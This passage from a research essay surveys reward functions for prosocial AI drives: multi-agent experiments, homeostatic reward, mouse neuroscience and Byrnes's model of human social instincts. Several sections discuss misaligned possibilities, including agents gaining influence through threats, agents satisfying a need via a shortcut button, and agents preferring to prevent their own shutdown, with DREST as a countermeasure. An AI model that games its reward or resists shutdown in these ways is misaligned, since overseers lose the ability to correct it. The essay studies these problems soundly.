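All versions of the influence drive beat the agents without a social drive. Jaques and colleagues present influence as better than the earlier drives, but it did better in only three of the six comparisons, and no version did better in both games. The Harvest figures leave out runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, with good reason, since these runs score well simply because one fewer agent is taking apples. Agents with the influence drive still scored higher than those without it when the researchers weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared the apples.

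In one Cleanup game, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. Agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This makes sense because agents could ignore the messages and would learn to follow only useful ones.

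In another test, one agent was trapped in a box, and another could either let it out or eat from an endless supply of apples. An agent rewarded only for apples never opened the box, while one with the influence reward opened it in 88% of trials, usually within the first few steps. An agent in a box can hardly react to anything, so releasing it makes it possible to influence. Opening the box may look like compassion, but the reward formula contains nothing about the trapped agent's welfare.

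Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others without cooperating. A threat could earn the reward just as a useful signal could. They describe the drive as a form of empowerment, meaning control over what happens next, in this case over what other agents do. This is a worrying drive to build into an AI that is meant to care about people, however well the groups did.

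### Bodily needs

Hunger is easier to write as a reward function than sympathy. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a set point. They define the drive D as the distance from the set point, and the reward as the amount by which this distance falls:

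D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

H lists the current levels hᵢ, and hᵢ* is the set point of each. When m and n are both 2, the drive D is the straight-line distance between the current levels and their set points. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water therefore has a drive of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A meal worth 3 units reduces the drive to 4, so the reward is 1. A second meal of the same size puts the animal 3 units above its set point for food, which raises the drive back to 5 and gives a reward of −1. An animal that was not thirsty would have received a reward of 3 for the first meal, so the formula also makes food less rewarding to a thirsty animal.

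Keramati and Gutkin proved that when an agent is rewarded for reducing its drive, maximizing discounted reward also minimizes its discounted deviations from the set point. The result requires discounting because, without it, each rise in the drive cancels against a later fall, and total reward depends only on the first and last states. An animal could then stay close to starvation for most of its life without losing any reward, provided it recovered in the end.

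Keramati and Gutkin also compared the formula with real behaviour. In an experiment, animals received ethanol every day after a warning signal. Their body temperature fell at first, but this effect disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with homeostatic reward learned the same response, because raising their temperature in advance kept them closer to the set point. The reward function explains this behaviour, although Keramati and Gutkin already knew the result they were trying to reproduce. The approach is still in use. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews it and suggests extending it to human motives beyond bodily needs.

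Some safety researchers like homeostatic reward because it lets an agent have enough of something. Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* that an agent with limited needs has less reason to do anything extreme. A November 2025 revision describes eight main test worlds. In the homeostasis worlds, an agent loses points for eating too much or too little, and where it also needs water, eating does not make up for a lack of water. In one world, food grows back more slowly when little is left, and never if the agent eats all of it. Others add gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit, to test whether it neglects its needs to get more. Pihlakas also proposes a cooperation score that goes up each time an agent lets another use a resource.

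These worlds provide fitness measures but no new drives. A researcher could use the cooperation score as F in a search for helpful reward functions. But the score counts the times one agent gave way to another, so it has the same weakness as any score based on outward behaviour. Pihlakas believes that specification gaming should not be possible in these worlds, because they combine several goals and give diminishing rewards, or penalties, for too much of one thing.

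A newer experiment casts doubt on whether limited reward gives this protection in general. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agents had three needs: seeing new things, picking things up and opening doors. Each need h ranged from 0 to 1 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of h² over the three needs, and the extra reward was the fall in the drive. Metoyer then gave some agents an action that immediately set all needs to zero without advancing the task.

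The needs started at 0.5, so the drive started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. An agent can collect at most 0.75 from satisfying its needs, however often it uses the button, because the drive has to rise before each later gain. The terms in the shaping formula of Ng and colleagues cancel in a similar way. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, adds a reward of about 0.98. The best strategy is therefore to press the button once or twice and still go to the goal.

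The agents did not learn this. With the button, 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 with the button and 20 of 20 without it. The failed agents' choices stayed nearly random. In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents with no needs solved the first task, compared with 1 of 20 agents that could satisfy their needs by pressing the button. A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for every agent to solve the task again.

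Metoyer fixed the predictions for each round of experiments in advance and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the main result more credible. That result concerns one standard learning algorithm and two small tasks, and another algorithm might find the better strategy. But the danger is easy to miss from the reward function alone, because the strategy that maximizes it was fine and the agents still failed to learn it.

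### Another agent's hunger

An agent that can need food could also need someone else to be fed. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with a game based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to a Partner who can't get food any other way. Each is either well fed or hungry. A well-fed agent becomes hungry with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the game ends early if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

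The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. The first received reward only for reducing its own hunger. The second had the same reward but could see whether the Partner was hungry, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy. In the third, with affective empathy, the Partner's hunger was part of the Possessor's own drive:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 · D_partner

The fourth combined the two, so it could see the Partner's hunger and also had a reason to reduce it.

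Being hungry adds 2.94 to an agent's drive. With the coupling, feeding a hungry Partner is therefore worth 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 to the Possessor. A well-fed Possessor that passes the food has a 10% risk of becoming hungry, an expected loss of 0.29, so it gains by helping. Without the coupling, it would take that risk and gain nothing. If both are hungry, the Possessor should eat first even with the coupling, because its own meal is worth twice as much to it as the Partner's.

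Only the two versions with the coupling learned to share. The Possessor that could see the Partner's hunger but was not affected by it behaved much like the one that could neither see it nor be affected by it. The affective version, which could not see when the Partner was hungry, passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. The version with both kinds of empathy passed food mostly when the Partner was hungry.

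The pattern was the same when the agents could move around. In one two-dimensional world, an agent occasionally had an accident and could not move until the other brought it food. Yoshida and Man show a coupled agent fetching food for its partner, which could then move again.

In the earlier experiments, the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's hunger level. In the last experiment, the Possessor had to estimate it from the Partner's expression. Each agent displayed an expression, a list of five numbers that depended on its hunger in the same way for both agents. The Possessor learned to estimate its own hunger from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expression. Its reward used the resulting estimate of the Partner's hunger.

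In a small corridor world, groups with the coupling alone survived for 2,147 steps on average. Those with both kinds of empathy survived for 2,625 or 2,812, depending on the Possessor's input, and those with only cognitive empathy for about 350. The margins of error for the coupled groups were several hundred steps. Surprisingly, coupled agents that used a random rule instead of learning to read expressions still survived much longer than uncoupled ones, averaging between 1,125 and 1,628 steps. Yoshida and Man do not have a full explanation for this, but some of the sharing evidently did not depend on reading the Partner correctly.

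This is the closest of these experiments to Sympathy Reward, which comes from believing that others feel good. The reward in the last version depends on the agent's own estimate of the Partner's state, so it arguably isn't behaviourist in Byrnes's sense. That could help, but it also creates a new way to fail, because an agent could lower its estimate of someone's distress by looking away or by making them look happy. Yoshida and Man gave their agents no such option. Metoyer's results suggest that adding one would be worthwhile, since an easy way to satisfy a need can ruin an agent that otherwise learns well.

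### Drives with no animal model

Two proposals from AI safety research have no obvious counterpart in animals. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, is meant to prevent damage that the designer forgot to mention. It penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve. In simplified form, the reward for taking action a in state s is

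r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The agent has a set of additional goals that it does not pursue. Qᵢ estimates how well it could do at goal i after a given action, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot could save time by pushing a crate into a corner, but could not then retrieve the crate. If the push reduces its prospects for a goal involving the crate from 0.8 to 0, and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.4. The penalty also applies to gains, so it discourages the agent from acquiring powers that its task does not require.

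The first tests used very small grid worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger, constantly changing world and suggested that the method needed more research before it could work there. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied the method to SafeLife with a single, randomly generated additional goal, and the agents did their tasks while avoiding many side effects. A person would benefit from such an agent's caution only indirectly, because the penalty measures changes in the agent's own options, and someone could come to harm without those options changing much.

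The other proposal concerns being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, including that its preferences are transitive, such an agent acts on its preference between what would happen if the button were pressed and if it were not. It will try to prevent the press if it expects to do more good by staying on, and to cause it if it expects to do more good by being off.

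Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called DREST to train agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. An agent plays a series of games and can influence how long each one lasts. It receives less reward each time it chooses a length it has chosen before. In a simplified version where each repetition halves the reward, two short games give a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while a short game and a long one give 1 + 1 = 2. The agent learns to vary the length and to do its task well whichever length it has chosen. Thornley and colleagues tested this on simple agents in grid worlds.

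If such training worked in general, an agent would have little reason to resist shutdown. It would not need to care about the people who might switch it off, and DREST gives it no reason to care about them. Still, these two proposals show that a designer can derive a useful drive from a safety problem without asking how any animal solves it.

### Care or cooperation that pays

High scores in Cleanup and Harvest are weak evidence of care, because every agent gets more reward when all of them cooperate. Testing for care requires a situation where an agent can help another and gets nothing back.

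Hughes and colleagues built three such games for pairs of agents in separate rooms. In the first, one agent has all the apples and can press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. In the second, it can give the other extra apples without any loss to itself. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did neither, while guilty agents did both significantly more often, so they gave away apples even when this could only reduce their own supply. In the economists' version of the first game, most people similarly give a stranger between 10% and 50% of their money.

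In the third game, an agent can destroy the other's remaining apples. Envious agents facing a richer partner did so, although they gained no apples by it. The same drive preserved the apples in Harvest, but here it looks like spite. Guilt is not quite concern for others either, because it responds to the gap between two agents. An agent can close that gap by eating less as well as by giving, and the formula produces no guilt when both agents have nothing.

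A reward that depends directly on how others are doing avoids this. Jaques and colleagues tried one that added the others' apples, multiplied by a weight of up to 2, to an agent's own. The best weight was 0.85, and the groups earned more, but very unequally. In every Cleanup solution that scored above 20 in total, at least one agent ended up with nothing. The drive counted only the sum, so it did not matter to these agents who got the apples, or whether they got any themselves. This is a kind of altruism, but most people would not want to install it without changes.

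Hughes and colleagues had deliberately avoided this kind of reward, because giving agents a share in the group's success assumes the altruism they wanted to explain. The same objection applies to Yoshida and Man. Their Possessor helps at some risk to itself, which goes beyond cooperating to get food, but it does so because they wrote the Partner's hunger into its drive. This is less of a problem for an engineer. Helping took more than seeing another's need, but simply coupling the Possessor's drive to that need was enough to produce it. This is evidence that a designer can produce helping, at least in a very small world, by putting another's need into the reward function.

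The ideas for most of the social drives came from observations and theories of behaviour in biology and economics. None of the researchers needed to know which neurons produce guilt or compassion. Guilt and envy came from a model of people's choices in money games, and the coupling came from work on empathy and on monkeys that share. Wang and colleagues took the idea of selecting reward networks by group success from theories of how evolution acts on groups. The influence reward is mainly an application of information theory, although Jaques and colleagues also point to social learning in humans.

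They could do without this knowledge partly because the simulator supplied the other agents' states directly. The agents of Hughes and of Wang received the others' earnings as numbers, and most of Yoshida and Man's coupled agents used the Partner's true hunger in the same way. No such number is available for a person. In the one experiment where agents had to infer another's need, the two agents' bodies and expressions followed identical rules, so each could learn about the other from itself. An AI has no hunger of its own from which to learn what a hungry person looks like. It would need another way to recognise how a person is doing, and its reward function would need access to that information.

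## What has neuroscience learned about innate drives?

An animal has to work out its companions' needs from what it can see, hear and smell, whereas a simulator can give an AI agent those needs as numbers. Brains evidently manage this, but nobody has yet shown how. Neuroscientists know much more about hunger, and their work on it is a good example of how to trace a drive in an animal.

### Tracing hunger in a mouse

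The hypothalamus of a mouse contains a small group of cells that make a protein called AgRP. These cells respond to hormones that signal the body's energy reserves, and they become much more active when the mouse goes without food. Their activity could plausibly cause hunger, but it could also be an effect of hunger. To find out, researchers have to control the cells, which they can do with optogenetics. They give one type of cell a light-sensitive protein, then shine light through a fibre in the brain to make those cells fire.

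In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), switching on only 800 AGRP neurons with light made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice ate more when the light activated more neurons or flashed faster. They needed no training, and they ate rather than drank, so the neurons were not just making them more active in general. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, adult mice that lose these neurons stop eating and starve to death.

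Recordings unexpectedly showed that the cells fall nearly silent within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite. This made it hard to explain how they could cause the mouse to eat, since they are quiet during the meal.

In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) tested whether activating hunger neurons before food is available increases later eating. They used light to stimulate the neurons for an hour in well-fed mice that had no food, then turned off the light and provided food. The mice ate almost as much as after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off at about 30 minutes of stimulation, and delaying the food by half an hour weakened it only a little. Some later part of the circuit evidently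 maintains the hunger signal, but the experiments did not identify which part.

Thirst works differently from hunger, so assuming that it followed the same plan would have been wrong. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst cells while water was available, mice licked at it 508 times on average, compared with 3 times for controls. An hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect.

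### What does hunger reward?

Knowing which cells make a mouse eat is not enough to write down its reward function. The hunger signal might be unpleasant, so that food is rewarding because it reduces the signal, as in artificial agents with homeostatic reward. Or the signal might make food more rewarding without being unpleasant itself. A hungry animal would learn to look for food in both cases, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing the cells' activity without feeding the animal. If hunger is unpleasant, the animal should work to switch the cells off. If hunger only makes food more rewarding, the animal has no reason to switch them off, and may even work to switch them on when food is around.

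Experiments on AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, give mixed evidence on whether hunger is unpleasant. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), mice avoided activation of these cells and came to prefer flavours and places paired with their inhibition, which suggests that it is. But Chen and colleagues found, as an earlier study had, that mice would not press a lever to switch the cells off. Their mice did press one to switch them on. With food in the cage, they alternated between pressing and eating, and ate 1.5 grams, compared with 0.39 grams when the lever was disconnected from the laser that activated the cells.

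Chen and colleagues then trained other mice with the same lever but without food. These mice pressed it no more than mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein, so the activity of the cells was not rewarding in itself. Mice that had trained with food kept pressing when tested without it, presumably because they had learned to associate the lever with good meals. Stimulation could also change what mice liked. The researchers stimulated the cells before giving mice the less popular of two calorie-free gels, strawberry and orange. After four of these sessions, the mice preferred that gel.

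Later studies have not settled the matter. Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, found that briefly inhibiting the cells helps mice learn about a particular place, as one would expect if relief from hunger is rewarding. *AgRP neuron activity promotes associations between sensory and nutritive signals* reports that activity in the cells strengthened the link between a flavour and its nutrients. In males the link strengthened because they consumed more during training, but in females it strengthened without extra consumption, which suggests that the food itself had become more rewarding. Both mechanisms may well exist.

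So a programmer who wanted to copy hunger, probably the best understood drive, would still have to choose between two reward functions or find a way to combine them. The evidence on thirst is clearer. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* concludes that animals drink to end an unpleasant state. The search over reward functions for the hungry and thirsty animal on the grid also produced a penalty for thirst, without using brain data.

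### Social drives in mice and rats

Neuroscientists have used the same methods on social behaviour. In 2014, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported that a group of cells in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, is active when mice look after pups. Mice that lost these cells were worse parents. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups, but when the researchers activated the cells with light, they groomed the pups instead. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech had found cells in another part of the hypothalamus that control aggression. When the researchers activated those cells, male mice attacked whatever was there, including females and inanimate objects.

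These experiments show that the hypothalamus contains circuits for caring for pups and for fighting, but a circuit can trigger a behaviour without rewarding it. A mouse could groom a pup almost by reflex. If the mouse has a drive to care for pups, it should also learn new ways to reach or protect them.

Loneliness looks more like a drive in this sense. Asterisk mentions a study from Dulac's laboratory on the unpleasant state that isolation produces in mice, which makes them seek company and interact more once they have it. In this study, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one group of hypothalamic cells that is active during isolation and another that is active when the animals meet again. The need for company builds up and is then satisfied, much like hunger, and the mice needed touch to satisfy it. This drive differs from concern for others, because a lonely mouse benefits from having a companion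 whether or not the companion is doing well.

Mice sometimes help an unconscious companion recover. Sun, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that mice sniff and groom the companion and, if it stays unresponsive, bite its mouth and pull its tongue, which helps to open its airway and makes it recover sooner. They do this more for companions they know, and they need certain oxytocin-producing cells in the hypothalamus to do it. They stop when the companion starts moving again. An inborn rule that made a motionless companion unpleasant would produce the same behaviour without any concern for how the companion feels.

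*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) points to two experiments in which rats helped in a more flexible way. Márquez and colleagues found that rats helped another rat by choosing a particular arm of a T-shaped maze, which a reflex cannot easily explain. Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed companions from restraints, but only those they were friendly towards. Even so, Byrnes notes that the rats might not need to sense what another rat feels. If happy rats squeak in a certain way and hearing the squeak is rewarding, a rat will learn to do whatever produces it. Similarly, the artificial agent opened a box because it received reward for influencing others. In both cases the helping is real, but it does not show which reward function produced it.

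### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles form lasting pairs, which few mammals do. Researchers long believed that the voles need the hormone oxytocin to bond, because drugs that block its receptor, the molecule through which it acts on cells, kept them from bonding. In 2023, Kristen Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to produce prairie voles without a working receptor. These voles still preferred their partners to strangers and raised their young.

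The drugs may have affected something other than the receptor, or the voles' brains may have compensated for the missing receptor as they developed. Such compensation can be powerful. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, destroying the hunger cells in newborn mice hardly affects feeding, although the same loss is fatal in adults. Mice that cannot make the AgRP protein also eat normally, even if they lack a second signalling molecule that the same cells release.

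A programmer who wants to copy a drive from the neuroscience literature needs the rule that the brain circuit carries out, meaning which signals go in and what reward comes out. Studies of single molecules rarely give that rule. A finding such as "oxytocin causes attachment" identifies only a component, which an artificial agent doesn't need and which voles can evidently bond without. The vole research also shows that a well-supported account can be wrong for decades when most of its support comes from one type of experiment.

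### The symbol grounding problem

The simulated mouse's programmer could attach a reward to the fourth square of the corridor because he or she had numbered the squares. Evolution could not attach rewards to friends or colleagues this way. If the cortex learns all its concepts after birth, as Byrnes believes, genes cannot specify which cells will come to represent a given person. He describes a person's knowledge as a vast collection of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823".

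Suppose someone hears from Jun that Xiu thinks he is cute. Some pattern of activity in his cortex represents this news, and his inborn circuits should respond with pleasure. He might have felt quite differently if Jun had named Fang instead, although the two patterns are made of much the same kinds of data. The circuits somehow have to respond to the right one. This is an instance of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how a thinking system connects its symbols to the things they stand for. Saying that the brain learns the connection explains little, because learning requires a signal that indicates when the answer is right, and something inborn has to provide that signal.

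Imprinting in geese suggests how this could work. For a few hours after hatching, goslings learn to follow a conspicuous object, which is normally their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes guesses that a crude inborn detector responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that its response trains a predictor that receives much more detailed visual information. When the critical period ends, the predictor stops learning but continues to recognise that particular goose, so the genes do not need to contain any information about what she looks like.

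Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that applies a similar idea to human infants. The model starts with a simple detector for one thing setting another in motion. Hands often move objects, so the detector's signal can serve as a label for learning to recognise hands. If the model is also given an inborn face detector and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, it can learn to tell where someone is looking. The model suggests that crude inborn signals can lead to a socially useful concept, and its designers could explore this without tracing a circuit in a living brain.

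### Reading another person's feelings

Byrnes's account of human social drives also combines crude detectors with learned predictors. He has since reworked it as a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He is more confident about the first two of the account's four parts than about the other two.

Byrnes's proposal begins with inborn detectors for other people. The brainstem has its own visual system, separate from the cortex, and Byrnes thinks it responds to faces and to the way people walk, while other parts of the brainstem respond to voices. These detectors pick up simple patterns and cannot identify individuals. Practically all animals have inborn behaviours that they direct only at their own species, which is good evidence that detectors of some kind exist. Byrnes conjectures that when any of these detectors fires, it turns on a shared signal in the hypothalamus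 or brainstem, which roughly means that the person is thinking of someone else. He tentatively places this signal in the preoptic part of the hypothalamus and suggests looking for it by finding the face detector and following its connections.

Detectors respond only to what is present, but people also get nervous when they are told there is a spider behind them. Byrnes explains this with what he calls short-term predictors. Each receives activity from the cortex and learns to predict what one inborn signal is about to do. After some experience with spiders, hearing the word is enough to activate the predictor, and its output can then set off the inborn reaction. In the same way, a thought about an absent friend can turn on the signal for another person. He cites research on supervised learning in the amygdala, one of the places where he expects to find such predictors.

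A predictor also has to learn at the right moments. If a spider runs past someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, that person should learn to fear spiders, not Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces the person's attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. When the person later imagines a spider, the predictor would still respond but not learn. Involuntary shifts of attention are familiar from everyday life, but Byrnes says he does not know which of several possible mechanisms switches learning on and off.

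The last ingredient is meant to explain how inborn circuits get information about what someone else is feeling. In the proposed mechanism, a predictor learns to recognise a person's tension from the way his cortex represents bodily feelings. It learns only while he pays attention to his own body, so his actual tension can always correct it. When he notices Zoe, who looks stressed, the signal for another person comes on and turns his attention away from his own body for a fraction of a second. The part of his cortex that represents feelings can then represent whatever fits the rest of his current thought, which is about Zoe, so it represents stress. The predictor responds as it would to his own stress, but because the signal for another person is on, his inborn circuits treat the result as information about her.

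The predictor must not learn at that moment. Suppose its output for Zoe's tension is 0.8, while the observer's own tension is 0.1. If the predictor corrected half the error each time, its output in the next three encounters would be 0.45, 0.28 and 0.19. It would soon learn that Zoe's tension doesn't predict the observer's own, and the observer's inborn circuits would stop receiving information about her.

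Beren Millidge, who also works on linking the brain to AI alignment, argued in 2023 that such an elaborate mechanism is unnecessary. In his view, empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits, because it follows from the way brains learn what is rewarding. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that have something in common, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge were right, artificial agents might develop empathy without any social term in their reward functions. In the food-sharing experiment by Yoshida and Man, the agent that could see its partner's hunger but had no stake in it did not learn to share. This result fits Byrnes's view better, though the simulated world was far too simple to decide the question.

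Yoshida and Man's agent judged its partner's hunger from what it had learned about its own. This mechanism is much like the one Byrnes proposes, but it relied on both agents showing hunger in the same way. In Byrnes's version, the observer could also learn about Zoe's stress from her voice or from a friend, as long as his concept of stress covers both himself and Zoe. The artificial agents show that it is possible to learn from oneself and apply the result to others, but not that human brains do it. No experiment has yet tested this part of Byrnes's account directly.

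### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Information about Zoe's feelings does not yet give anyone a reason to care about them. Byrnes suggests that another inborn circuit turns it into reward. He describes this circuit in diagrams, but one can write a simplified version as

r = a · f · p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The observer's momentary arousal, a, reflects how important the encounter feels. If a friend seems to be in pain, with p at −0.6, f at 1 and a at 0.5, the observer receives a reward of −0.3 and has a reason to help. If the person is an enemy, with f at −1, the same pain brings a reward of 0.3, which would explain spite. The formula includes a because people may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss but react more strongly to the boss's mood.

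Byrnes argues that the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. The detectors respond especially strongly when someone makes eye contact or walks up and says "hey". At such moments, the other person is nearly always thinking about the observer. If that person seems pleased, the pleasure probably has to do with the observer, who thus receives reward for being liked, although no part of the circuit represents being liked. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

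| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Compassion and the wish for approval vary somewhat independently between people, which seems odd if they come from one circuit. Byrnes explains this by saying that people differ in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to seek approval. He therefore expects people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this and does not consider it a strong prediction.

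Byrnes calls this part of his account speculative and "oversimplified at best", and there is little evidence for it. Nobody has located the friend-or-enemy signal or shown that compassion and the wish for approval share a circuit. He used to think people want approval from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from those who make an encounter feel important. He changed his mind because the new view fit everyday experience better. Everyday experience is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but many different circuits could fit it.

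It is also uncertain how much Approval Reward can explain. Byrnes uses it to explain why people follow and enforce norms. A commenter on *Social drives 2* objects that approval can keep people enforcing a norm once others do, but that something else must have started the practice, especially for harmless matters such as fashion. Byrnes agrees and suggests that such social patterns may first arise from non-social causes.

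If the account is roughly right, Sympathy Reward differs from kindness because it depends on what the observer believes. He can escape an unpleasant feeling by looking away from someone who is suffering, or by persuading himself that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or doing fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his explanation is that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate because others would admire them for it, a pleasure that comes from Approval Reward.

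Sympathy Reward can respond to the wrong things, such as teddy bears. Because it depends only on how others seem to feel, it also gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes believes Approval Reward usually prevents this. An engineer who copied Sympathy Reward but left out Approval Reward might therefore build something quite unlike a compassionate person.

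### Inborn concepts and the idea of a brain reward function

The symbol grounding problem is this difficult only if the cortex begins without concepts. If evolution had placed a concept of another mind in a particular part of the cortex, inborn circuits could connect to it. Many evolutionary psychologists and some philosophers do think people are born with specialised abilities for language and for understanding what others think.

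Byrnes accepts that regions of the cortex differ, so the genes could specify roughly where patterns related to hearing or vision will form. But this would not help to distinguish news about Xiu from news about Fang. He compares the genes to the source code of an image classifier. A programmer who can edit the code but not the training pictures cannot make the trained network confused about the tyres of one particular model of car. This argument is convincing for such specific knowledge, but less so for something as general as a face or another agent. Byrnes admits that one could reject his view of the cortex because of the symbol grounding problem, though he does not think that is the right conclusion.

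Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain has a reward function at all. A reward function returns a single number, but Asterisk reports that even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. In songbirds, what counts as reward depends on learning and social context. Some dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song, and the circuit suppresses these corrective signals when the bird sings to a mate instead of practising.

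Byrnes proposes that the brain has perhaps hundreds or thousands of inborn teaching signals. One rates how good a thought is overall, and others train predictors for such things as goosebumps or running away. By reward he means a signal inside the brain, not something in the world such as cheese, so it can depend on memories and beliefs as long as an inborn rule determines how. The songbird supports him in this sense, because its reward comes from a comparison with a learned memory. But the more broadly reward is defined, the less a programmer learns from knowing that the brain has a reward function. The programmer would still need the rule for each signal, and neuroscience has not yet confirmed any of these rules for human social drives.

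## What can brains show that artificial agents cannot?

Neuroscientists have not confirmed the rule behind any human social drive, but anyone can study the people who have these drives. Many of them are kind and also clever enough to design bridges and run governments. No artificial agent has become both kind and that clever through its reward function alone. The agents that learned to share food lived in very small worlds. Language models can do far more, but they learned from text by people who already had the drives. Studying humans therefore provides evidence that has not come from experiments on artificial agents, and some of it doesn't require looking inside a brain.

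### Proof that it is possible

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that alignment researchers should study how people get their values before inventing designs of their own. Their example is an old puzzle about how to program an AI to want real diamonds, not just a sensor reading that reports them. Any mathematical scheme for doing this might fail, but some people already want diamonds, so there must be a correct explanation of how a mind comes to want them, even if nobody knows it yet. Turner compares the mathematical schemes to a friend's suggestion to look for a lost phone at one exact latitude and longitude. He is equally critical of attainable utility preservation, which he helped invent, and regards the idea that it would make a powerful AI cautious as unfounded speculation compared with the evidence from people.

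Turner also asks the reader to imagine an alien whose species solved the alignment problem long ago. The alien has forgotten how, but it can leave behind a few billion working examples, and researchers would surely start by studying them. Turner acknowledges that nobody aligned people on purpose, but people are still examples that researchers can study.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if people can bring about a good future, an AI sufficiently like them probably can too, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. The second claim is close to a tautology, since building a better-than-human AI would itself be something people did. The first depends on how much like people the AI has to be.

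It is hard to say what brains can show that artificial agents cannot, because what demonstrably works is a combination of a reward function, a learning algorithm, a body, a childhood and a society of other people. To conclude that some reward function produces compassion, one has to show that the reward function is the part that matters. On Millidge's view, empathy comes from the way brains learn, so an engineer should copy the learning algorithm instead. Byrnes disputes this view in *Against empathy-by-default*.

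Upbringing alone is not enough to make someone care about others. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and Byrnes notes that these stories often end with someone badly injured. A child must have something inborn that a wolf lacks, but their brains differ in many ways besides the reward function. Psychopaths, who can plan well without caring about anyone, are better evidence that general learning ability is not enough, though they don't show what else is needed.

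Many plans for AI safety already rely on human decency, because they put a trusted person in charge of the AI. In the discussion of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, one participant argues that researchers should find out why we trust some people instead of treating that trust as a black box. The existence of trustworthy people shows that there is an explanation, but not how to write it as code.

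### A billion lifetimes

Human drives have also been tested for a very long time, in deserts and cities, through famines and great wealth, and under thousands of different customs. No experimenter could give a generally intelligent agent a similar test. One can estimate how much confidence this record justifies.

Suppose a drive fails in a share p of all lives, and that n independent lives go by without a failure. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

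(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 successes in a row, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. After a billion, the limit is 3 in a billion. Chang and colleagues retested their winning reward function with only five random seeds. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but under the exact formula, five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

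Human lives are not independent, however. People have similar genes and bodies, and they live in societies that influence one another, so a flaw in one person's drives is likely to exist in many others. Survey statisticians correct for this with a correlation c, which is 0 if the outcomes of two lives have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they are always the same. The n lives then count as only

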